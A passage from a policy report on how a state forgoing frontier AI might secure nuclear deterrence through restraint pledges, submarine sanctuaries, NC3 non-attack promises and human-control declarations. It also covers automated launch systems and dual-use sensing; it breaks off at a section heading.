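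Those preparations carry their own risks. Winter-Levy points out that driving launchers faster leads to more accidents, and that sending fewer radio signals or giving local commanders more authority to fire also makes mistakes more likely. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces, for instance to get faster warning of an attack. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones.

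In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Sabotaging the rival's AI projects is a less extreme option, but Pimpale thinks it would work only before the rival's lead became overwhelming. A worried state would therefore have to act on a forecast, years before anyone could know whether the weapons it feared would work.

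## What the pledge could say

A leading state could promise anything from leaving a rival's submarines off its target lists to keeping its AI systems away from whole fields of research. A stronger promise would be broken earlier, so the forgoing state would have more time to respond if it noticed the breach. Stronger promises also forbid a larger share of ordinary military and scientific work. The strongest promise is not the easiest to check, because outsiders can see a new satellite fleet much more easily than a target list or a line of research.

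| Promise | What it forbids | What it leaves open | When a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to target second-strike forces | Planning or carrying out attacks on submarines, mobile launchers and other retaliatory weapons | Finding and tracking them, and building the means to destroy them | When a planner assigns a weapon to one of them |
| Not to attack or penetrate NC3 | Disrupting command networks or, in the stronger form, entering them at all | Hunting the weapons themselves; missile defence | At the first disruption or, in the stronger form, the first entry |
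| Not to deploy certain systems | Fielding, for example, a large fleet of radar satellites or interceptors | Designing and testing them | When the system enters service |
| Not to develop them | Design work, prototypes and tests | Basic research, and work with another stated purpose | At the first test or the start of the programme, depending on the wording |
| Not to let AI research pursue them | Setting AI systems to work on the problem | Accidental discoveries, and research by people | When somebody gives the instruction |

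### Gottemoeller's sanctuary

Gottemoeller starts with the weakest promise, under which nuclear states would agree to give second-strike forces "sanctuary" so that nobody would target them. The states would then make those forces more predictable to each other. They could exchange information, discuss openly how to improve survivability, set up secure links between leaders, and even agree on measures to defend the forces directly. Finally, they would seek verifiable limits on weapons and technologies to increase their confidence in the sanctuary. She concedes that the history of technology control "is not encouraging", and that limits on hardware will not be enough when so much depends on software.

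The declaration alone would change little. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Official statements may still matter, because rivals plan around them. Perse (1986) suggested in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* that American statements may have encouraged Moscow to expect attacks on its missile submarines.

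India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear infrastructure, and PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* counts this among the few arms control agreements still in effect. It covers installations such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the two governments exchange lists of them every January. No state could safely share such a list of submarines and launchers that must stay hidden to survive.

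Even this weak promise would conflict with American policy, which includes planning for damage limitation and therefore targeting the other side's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* cites an August 2026 news report that Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy, wants to keep damage limitation but give it less emphasis.

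Gottemoeller expects the big nuclear powers to become vulnerable together, which would give each a selfish reason to offer sanctuary. She also insists that the United States must not fall behind in technology. If it did, she writes, its forces would be vulnerable while others' were not, and nuclear weapons "will not save us". A state that forgoes the technology would accept that risk, so it could not count on the shared vulnerability that makes her bargain attractive. Nothing has come of her proposal so far.

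### Cold War plans to protect submarines

A treaty can protect hidden submarines by designating a protected area of sea, without identifying individual boats. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1972 that each superpower keep its anti-submarine forces out of large ocean areas where the other's missile submarines could patrol. In a conventional war, a submarine on its way to its protected area would identify itself by surfacing or by towing a buoy that emitted a special signal.

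In *SSBN Survivability*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hayes (1982) assessed submarine sanctuaries and four other ideas. He asked whether the two sides could verify and enforce each one, whether it required the same of both, and whether the United States should want it. An attacker would know to look in the sanctuary, so it has to be large. Hayes cites a rough estimate that a one-megaton underwater explosion could crush a submarine 3 to 5 nautical miles away. At that range, covering a million square kilometres would take about 3,700 to 10,000 such weapons, while covering Lake Superior would take only about 300 to 850.

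In March 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed withdrawing missile submarines from their wide patrol areas and keeping them in smaller ones. Garwin's proposal had instead restricted the forces that hunt them. The White House replied that Brezhnev's offer was "not a serious proposal" because American submarines would be easier to find in a smaller area. Hayes suggested "half a sanctuary", in which the United States would keep its hunters out of, say, the Kara Sea without confining its own submarines, and would demand a Soviet concession in return. This is close to a one-sided restraint pledge, though conditional on that concession.

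The other proposals he assessed would have limited particular ways of hunting:

- **A ban on trailing missile submarines with active sonar.** A crew would know if someone was following it this way. The United States trailed submarines by listening, so it had little to lose, but Hayes expected it to refuse for fear that limits on listening would come next.
- **A cap on attack submarines.** One estimate was that the United States would need 455 of them to trail 75 Soviet missile submarines covertly. It had 79, and wanted them for other wartime tasks.
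- **A ban on large, fixed active sonars.** Neither side had any, and building one would be obvious. Again the US Navy would have worried about the precedent, this time for its SOSUS microphones.
- **A ban on testing warheads that explode underwater.** Hayes thought this worthwhile but doubted that it would be watertight, because a state might develop such a warhead without a full test.

None of these proposals became a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed zones free of anti-submarine forces in 1987, and the US Navy's chief, Admiral Carlisle Trost, dismissed the idea as a "new peace offensive" that would reduce stability, according to the Naval Submarine League. American participants in unofficial talks had themselves raised the idea of submarine sanctuaries. Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander and arms negotiator, wrote in 1993 that Soviet negotiators had never seriously pursued such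 limits in nine years of START talks, because the Soviet nuclear force depended mainly on land-based missiles. A Russian commander revived the idea that year but made no formal proposal.

Brooks also argued that the limits were unnecessary because no prudent planner could expect to destroy the whole Russian submarine fleet, and losing submarines one at a time over days or weeks would not force a leader to fire the remaining missiles before losing them. This was a good argument in 1993, but it would fail against a sensor that exposed every submarine at once, which is what a forgoing state would fear from AI.

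In 2009 the physicists Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel proposed that the United States keep its attack submarines out of Russia's side of the Arctic. *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (Regehr 2018) describes policy moving the other way. In March 2018 the US submarine force said the main role of its attack submarines was to hold an adversary's strategic assets at risk, including missile submarines on patrol. *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans* (Singer 2017) supports patrol limits for a different reason, which is that they would let a government attacked from the sea tell whose submarine had fired.

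### Promises to leave command networks alone

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States, China and Russia firmly commit not to attack each other's nuclear command and control. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes a later version by Scott Malcomson, who thought the promise might also save the three countries some of the cost of modernising their nuclear defences, and that they might eventually share intelligence about other groups trying to break in. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) compiles unclassified material so that American and Chinese experts can at least discuss the subject.

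The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) warned that a treaty limited to offensive arms would not do enough about threats to command systems. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, suggested starting with a deal between the United States and either Russia or China, and thought one might be possible within five years. These ideas have led to discussion and further proposals, but no public commitment among the three countries.

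The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) contains the most recent draft wording. It drew on three years of meetings between experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Under the draft, these states would promise not to develop, deploy or use AI "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" to one another's nuclear capabilities. They would also promise not to launch cyberattacks on NC3 or on the channels that leaders use in a crisis.

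Two details weaken the draft. It refers to AI applications "in NC3 systems", so a state could argue that the pledge doesn't cover a hacking model run from an ordinary intelligence agency. It also depends on intent, which an intruder can always deny. Bugos notes that finding an intruder reveals almost nothing about what the intruder wanted.

Wording based on what an intruder does would be clearer. Bugos distinguishes between reading data without permission, altering it, and making it unavailable. A promise not to attack NC3 would forbid the last two, while a promise not to penetrate NC3 would forbid all three, including spying that might warn a state of an imminent launch. The forgoing state has good reason to want the broader promise, because an intruder who can read its orders may soon be able to block them. But the leading state would give up intelligence that it probably values highly.

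### Protecting deterrents or limiting the lead

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what governments could promise if AI chips carried a security processor that could prove how owners used the chips. They distinguish a sovereignty guarantee from a balance of power guarantee. The first is a promise that one state's AI development will not threaten the sovereignty of others, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifts. The second limits how far one state can get ahead of the others.

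The sovereignty guarantee has two versions. In one, a state promises not to *develop* technology that would undermine nuclear deterrents, which is close to the restraint pledge. In the other, it promises not to *deploy* powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie speculate that a state could train a drone to refuse offensive missions and prove this to others. But they ask which counterforce strikes on an adversary's territory would still count as "defensive", and advocates of damage limitation would presumably answer that many would.

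A guarantee of a balance of power could take several forms. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, but better algorithms would keep producing stronger models from the same computing power. They could cap what models can do, but this would require tests that a determined state couldn't cheat. They could share access to the best models, give each other a veto over new training runs, or move all frontier development into a joint project. They could also limit the size of their armed forces, although that would do little about cyberattacks or better strategy.

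Aarne and Petrie think leading states would vastly prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it lets them keep most of the benefits of AI. Lagging states may want the other kind, mainly because they would be in a weak position by the time an unexpected weapon appeared. The two are not mutually exclusive. A forgoing state has accepted that its rival will lead, but it could still ask for access to the rival's models to test its own networks, or for a veto over the riskiest military research.

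### Technology that nobody has listed

If the pledge lists banned systems, everyone knows what to look for, but the list goes out of date. One draft treaty that Hayes discusses defined attack submarines as nuclear-powered. That definition would not cover today's battery-powered drones, even in a swarm built to trail missile submarines. Bugos sees a similar problem with AI, which could become part of almost any weapon and upset any definition states had agreed on.

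The alternative is to ban an effect, such as leaving another state unable to retaliate. This would cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, but the two sides could disagree for years about whether a particular system had that effect. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, would put the burden of proof on the state that wants the system, by allowing new surveillance systems to be deployed only if they are shown to make nuclear use less likely. An honest government could rarely prove that about a radar satellite, because it can help both to detect preparations for an attack and to plan one.

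Negotiators have combined the two approaches before. The ABM Treaty limited the defences of its day, and an agreed statement made future systems based on "other physical principles" subject to discussion. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems, which started a long dispute. New START let either side raise the emergence of a new kind of strategic offensive arm in a joint commission. Bugos recommends a stronger version of that provision in a future treaty.

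Banning development would catch new technology earlier, as long as other countries can observe the development. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, proposed a ban on researching, producing, flight testing or deploying nuclear-powered cruise missiles. Flight tests can be observed, but a program that recognises submarines in old sonar recordings needs no comparable test. Aarne and Petrie conclude that ruling out unforeseen technologies would eventually require monitoring a country's entire research ecosystem. They think this might be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems did most of the research and ran on chips that could report on it, though it would still be very intrusive.

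A narrower promise would be easier to start with. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites by striking them directly from the ground. Bugos reports that seven other countries made the same promise within months, and that more than 150 voted for a UN resolution supporting it. Russia and China were not among the seven. The promise covers one act that others can see and does not restrict the weapons themselves.

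### Who would be protected

The Future of Life Institute would start with the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and add the others later. Gottemoeller also focuses on those five but acknowledges that India, Pakistan and North Korea have similar concerns.

North Korea is the hardest case. American interceptors in Alaska and California exist largely to stop its missiles, and a search for mobile launchers is most likely to succeed there because the country is small. Protecting its deterrent would mean treating North Korea as a legitimate nuclear power and giving up defences that Washington has spent decades building. North Korea also presumably has no frontier AI programme to give up in exchange.

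Leaving North Korea out creates a different problem, because a radar satellite that tracks its launchers also passes over China. Interceptors in orbit would also pass over both countries. Beijing would see the capability it feared, along with an assurance that it was meant for someone else. North Korea is also now formally aligned with Russia militarily, according to Firstpost's *Russia says New START proposal seeks to avert adverse global outcomes*, so Moscow might object to the exclusion. A limit on interceptors could help if the leading state kept enough to stop a small North Korean attack but too few to matter against China. That would become harder as North Korea built more missiles.

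Allies complicate the pledge. Aarne and Petrie point out that it would indirectly protect countries that rely on a forgoing state's nuclear weapons, but countries that rely on the leading state may feel less safe. If Washington gave up damage limitation, Japan and South Korea might doubt that it would risk American cities to defend them. Allies also own some of the relevant sensors and submarines. A promise that bound only the United States would let Japan go on tracking Chinese submarines and pass on the results. During the Cold War, the Norwegian official Johan Jørgen Holst similarly worried that a Soviet sanctuary in the Barents Sea would undermine Norway's place in NATO's maritime surveillance.

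### A specimen clause

The text of New START, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, states the basic obligation briefly and leaves definitions to a protocol. A restraint pledge on the same pattern might read:

> (1) No Party shall attack another Party's protected forces, track them in preparation for an attack, or enter the networks that carry their orders. (2) No Party shall develop, test or deploy a system on the Protocol's list, or any new system that could, alone or with the first Party's other forces, leave another Party unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. (3) No Party shall direct AI systems to do research towards such a system. (4) A Party that discovers a technology with this effect shall disclose it to the other Parties and wait 180 days before deploying it. (5) The Protocol defines these terms, and the Parties shall review its list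 every year.

The clause mentions AI only where it limits research. If it banned only "AI-enabled" systems, lawyers could argue over whether the ban covered a satellite that AI had designed but that ran ordinary software. But the broader wording may forbid existing practice. An American attack submarine that trails a Chinese missile submarine to be ready to sink it would break paragraph 1 as soon as the pledge took effect, even if it used no AI.

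The pledge includes the words "alone or with its other forces" because missile defence is most dangerous in combination with a first strike. Those words would also cover accurate nuclear missiles that have been in service for decades, so paragraph 2 applies only to *new* systems. The parties would then have to decide whether a software update makes an old satellite new. For this purpose, an updated satellite should count as new, since an update may be all the leading state needs.

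The Protocol would have to define "unable to retaliate" by the number of warheads that survive an attack. If the threshold is one, almost nothing would violate the clause. If it is 100, North Korea, which has fewer warheads than that, would count as unable to retaliate even before an attack. The Protocol would also have to identify the protected networks, and a list of them would be useful to an attacker. Describing the networks by function would reveal less, but an intruder in a satellite that also carries conventional traffic could then claim not to have known that the satellite was protected.

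The clause does not cover a war in which the protected state fires a nuclear weapon first. No American president is likely to honour a promise to leave that state's remaining missiles alone while they are being prepared for launch, so Paragraph 1 should lapse once a protected state uses nuclear weapons. The bans on development and deployment have to apply before that point, so the leading state would enter such a war without the systems it would most want. Advocates of damage limitation would object to this more than to anything else in the clause.

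Paragraph 3 is the easiest to evade without lying. A laboratory could ask an AI system for a way to track whales and receive a method that also finds submarines. Nobody would have directed research towards a banned system, so only the duty to disclose in paragraph 4 would apply. That duty may matter more than the ban. In the illustrative case of better software for existing sensors, the forgoing state was exposed for 33 months, 24 of them because it hadn't noticed the advance. Immediate disclosure would cut the exposure to nine months, and adding the 180-day wait would cut it to about three. Extending the wait to nine months would eliminate the exposure, provided the leading state disclosed the method.

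## Why promises of human control over launch do not protect others

No nuclear power has made a promise like the specimen clause. Several have made the narrower promise that people rather than AI will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That promise limits how a state handles its own weapons, so it does little for a rival that fears losing its deterrent.

### What governments have declared

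| Date | Who | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the UK and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | Supporters of a blueprint on military AI, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the United States | Nuclear decision-making |
| 16 November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
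| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions | Entire NC3 systems |
| 16 July 2026 | Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome | Decisions about war, peace and human survival |
| 4 December 2026 | The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |

None of these is a binding treaty commitment on AI. The 2022 promise, made in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, commits the three governments to "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Two years later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

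The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both formulas and goes further by demanding human control and oversight of whole NC3 systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems will not start a nuclear attack on their own. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the United States.

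France, the UK and the United States opposed a text close to their own promise. They may have objected to its wider scope or to the call to publish doctrine. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime". The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

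RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state abstained from or voted against the NC3 resolution. China must therefore have abstained, and India and Pakistan presumably did too. Pakistan had endorsed the 2024 blueprint from a summit on responsible military AI. Russia and India have made no comparable promise, though Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad support among Russian experts for keeping people in charge. In India, retired officers and academics have taken up the question, but the government has not.

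The Rome declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), came from individuals, not states. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that its supporters want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. A 2025 Nobel assembly came closer to what a forgoing state would want. UChicago News reports that its members called for restraint on missile defence as well as human control, because they considered defences and offensive weapons intrinsically linked.

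The first conference to review the nuclear ban treaty issued the newest appeal for human control on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### How to keep the promise and still prepare a disarming strike

The affirmation by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover finding a submarine, entering a command network or shooting down a missile, none of which involves using a nuclear weapon.

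Suppose a leading state spends five years preparing to disarm a rival. Its AI systems search sonar recordings for missile submarines and radar images for mobile launchers. AI agents break into the rival's command network and find out which links carry launch orders. Other systems design cheap interceptors and guide them in flight. A planning program assigns weapons to every target and revises the plan whenever a launcher moves.

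A state can fully keep a promise of human control over launch and still carry out a disarming strike. The president could read the plan, question the generals for a day and order the attack, and officers could then check the codes and two people in each crew agree to launch. The state would probably want this much human control anyway, because a disarming strike has to come at a moment the attacker chooses. If it used only conventional missiles, a promise about nuclear launch wouldn't apply at all.

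The French, British and American wording is somewhat stricter because it covers actions that inform a decision. Read strictly, it would require people to take part in producing the target list. An analyst would meet that requirement by checking and approving the AI's list, but this would not make the rival any safer.

The UN resolution does not clearly cover attacks on a rival's NC3, so states would have to promise separately not to carry them out. The Assembly demanded human control of NC3 systems without specifying who must maintain it, and a state with an intruder in its network could argue that the intruder was violating the resolution. But in the next paragraph the Assembly asks nuclear states for policies on their own systems, and it mentions intrusion only in the preamble, as one of the technical weaknesses of AI.

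People who are fully in control may still choose to attack an opponent's command network. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. People made all of these choices, though real leaders would presumably be more cautious than players in a game.

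Even the narrow promise of human control over a state's own launches is vague. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" goes ahead unless a person stops it. Su and colleagues note that governments haven't agreed which arrangement counts as human control, or which steps before a launch it should cover. The experts in Rome had similar trouble, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

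### What the declarations are good for

The declarations do protect other states from one danger, an accidental launch. During the Oko false alarm of 1983, the Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was an error and reported a malfunction to his superiors. If Oko had been able to launch missiles by itself, millions of Americans might have died.

A person in Petrov's position has to be willing to overrule the machine. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which some people monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others monitored it without one. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

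Biased data can also mislead people who are still in charge. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs. This contributed to a second scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. A serious human-control promise would therefore cover training and testing, and give people time to think.

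Supporters also value the declarations as a precedent. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls China's agreement with the United States a valuable first step but says much work remains. The agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can settle on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons even while they compete over both.

The 2024 agreement on human control over launch was easy to reach. Horowitz notes that leaders want to control escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work, so both already have good reasons not to let a machine decide. Scharre and Depp say that putting AI into nuclear operations is not currently a Pentagon priority. A restraint pledge, by contrast, would require the leading state to give up capabilities that its planners want, so the 2024 agreement is weak evidence that states could agree on one.

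The strongest practical argument for the declarations may be that they give officials something to discuss. The UN resolution calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes human control as necessary but insufficient. It proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and calls for nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

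Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, through which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. If these exchanges later covered what each side's AI does to the other's forces, they could help a state that forgoes using AI to undermine others' deterrents. So far, the declarations of human control over launch don't commit any state to discussing this.

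### Why a threatened state might automate

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may launch on warning, let local commanders fire without further orders, or let a machine make part of the launch decision. Each weakens the human control that the declarations are meant to preserve.

The best-known case is the Soviet Perimeter system. Once officers had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a more junior official in a protected bunker. Horowitz describes a similar version in which Perimeter also fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. Accounts differ on the details and on whether the system was ever fully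 deployed.

Perimeter may have made war less likely in one way, because a leader who trusted it had less need to launch on a doubtful warning. But a false reading combined with a broken communications link could have given a junior officer the power to start a nuclear war.

Perimeter might even have satisfied the 2024 affirmation, since in most accounts a person still made the final decision. The affirmation doesn't specify how senior or well informed that person must be, or how much time they must be given to think.

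Some Americans, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). They argue this partly because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond.

In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues quote an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They conclude that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. Pakistan had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions only eight months before the strike, but a person who has 30 seconds to review a machine's assessment can do little more than accept it.

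Horowitz argues that a state is more likely to use AI dangerously if it doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. AI can give a nuclear force speed and endurance but make it somewhat less reliable, and a state with a secure deterrent has little reason to accept that tradeoff. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as likely to be more tempted. He thinks the argument may also explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear roles, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.

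A rival's restraint could change whether automating launch makes a state safer. Suppose an automated launch system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of firing by mistake but would deter any disarming strike, and that without it the state faces a 1 per cent annual chance of a successful one. If the state considers the two disasters equally bad, automation cuts its yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent. But if a believable pledge of restraint reduced the chance of a disarming strike to 0.01 per cent, automation would raise the yearly risk from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Governments can't measure these chances, but they have to make a similar judgement.

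Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his argument yet, since states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear forces. Better AI could also recognise a launch sooner, which would give a worried state's leaders longer to consider their response while leaving the decision to them.

A restraint pledge that protected only nuclear forces would also do little to remove two reasons to automate. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and Horowitz suggests that machines may appeal to them because machines don't join coups. AI may also speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear being defeated before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons.

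Giving up frontier AI wouldn't stop a state from automating launch, because the Soviet Perimeter system worked without any modern AI. A state that gave it up and then lost confidence in its second strike could build something similar from old technology, or use weaker AI that was more likely to make mistakes.

### Experiments with automated nuclear threats

A state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Threats against a nuclear power are normally hard to believe because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A leader who has handed the decision to a computer can claim to have no way of backing down. Thomas Schelling compared this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

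Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the UK. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries if NATO uses them. In one variant, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched it on.

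The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public, about half of whom read each variant. When the nuclear threat was made explicit, even without automation, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for ignoring the warning fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording, leaving out a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both variants in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

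| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer supported defying it | No significant difference |

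Oddly, automation made the MPs more inclined to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and preferred not to gamble. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify a retreat to the public if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

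Only the first experiment clearly found that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, although Schwartz and Horowitz's summary in their 2026 article attributes both effects to the results as a whole. The scenario also had intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on, which removed a large practical problem, because a real government might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. The participants were the targets of the threat, so the experiments can't show whether a leader would dare to build such a system.

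However, the results suggest a reason to automate that is unrelated to fear of a disarming strike. A state with a perfectly safe deterrent could still use an automated threat to seize territory. Counterforce restraint would weaken the defensive case for automation but not this offensive one.

In return for its restraint pledge, a leading state could therefore ask the forgoing state to promise not to automate its launches or delegate them to junior officers, and to publish how it keeps that promise. This would reduce the leading state's own risk from an accident, which gives it a selfish reason to offer restraint. But the forgoing state would be giving up a form of insurance, and it would probably refuse until it had some evidence that the leading state was keeping its pledge.

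## Telling nuclear counterforce from conventional and civilian sensing

The specimen clause forbids a state to track protected forces "in preparation for an attack", so whether tracking breaks the pledge depends on its purpose. Purpose is hard to judge from outside because much of the same equipment has other uses. Navies hunt submarines that carry no nuclear weapons, air forces hunt conventional missiles, and scientists use radar satellites and underwater microphones to study floods and earthquakes.

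### One sensor, several uses

The software is just as adaptable. Its main steps are detecting, labelling and tracking objects, and only the labelling depends much on the target. A model that can tell buses from lorries in radar images may need only some extra labelled images to tell lorries from missile launchers, and a tracking program can follow any of them.

A navy defending Taiwan or its own aircraft carriers would have to hunt Chinese attack submarines, and the aircraft, sonar and drones it used could also find missile submarines. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that the other side may be unable to tell which kind a navy is hunting. Underwater drones could make this worse, because a navy can use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk. A promise to spare missile submarines would give the navy a reason to get better at recognising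 them, because if it deleted its recordings of Chinese missile submarines, it would be more likely to sink one by mistake.

Radar satellites can map floods because still water reflects the pulse away from the satellite and appears dark. Software compares images from before and after the flood to find what has changed. The same comparison over a missile garrison can show which vehicles have left. But a flood lasts for days, so an image every day or so may be enough, while an attacker following a launcher needs one every few minutes. Militaries can also legitimately use such frequent coverage to find conventional missiles before they hit ships and air bases.

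Listening devices on the seabed also have many users. After the Cold War, the US Navy let scientists use its SOSUS microphones to study whales and undersea eruptions. Researchers can now use an ordinary telecommunications cable as a sensor. They send laser pulses down the fibre and measure the light that scatters back, which changes when an earthquake or sound wave stretches the glass. The international network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses 11 stations to detect explosions at sea. Eleven are enough because the sound of a large underwater explosion can cross an ocean. A quiet submarine is detectable only within tens of kilometres, so a network for tracking submarines needs far more sensors, much closer together.

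### A missile with two kinds of warhead

China's DF-26, a mobile missile that can reach the American base on Guam, makes the distinction even harder to draw. Crews can swap its conventional warhead for a nuclear one through a hinged door, according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency report described in The Washington Times. The agency calls this feature unique among China's nuclear-capable systems. A satellite could identify the launcher and still not show which warhead the missile carried.

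A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites a Pentagon count of 300 launchers for these Chinese intermediate-range missiles in 2025, 50 more than a year earlier. The Bulletin's *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that China has assigned only about 100 nuclear warheads to all its regional missiles. If a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role and China mixes them at random with the rest, an attack on five launchers has an 87 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher, and an attack on ten has a 98 per cent chance.

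A 2020 article in The Diplomat argued that any attack on DF-26 launchers would amount to nuclear counterforce, because any of them could be used in nuclear retaliation. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, despite its public promise of no first use. Acton (2020) also warns in *Is It a Nuke?* that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart before launch, so a state might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

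China may want to keep the ambiguity. Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that separating its nuclear and conventional missile forces might weaken its ability to deter American attacks on the conventional ones. If the pledge protected every launcher that could fire a nuclear missile, it would also cover about 200 DF-26 launchers that have only a conventional role. A forgoing state could then protect more of its missiles by making them dual-capable. If the pledge protected only launchers with nuclear warheads aboard, nobody outside China would know which ones those were.

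### When military and civilian uses look alike

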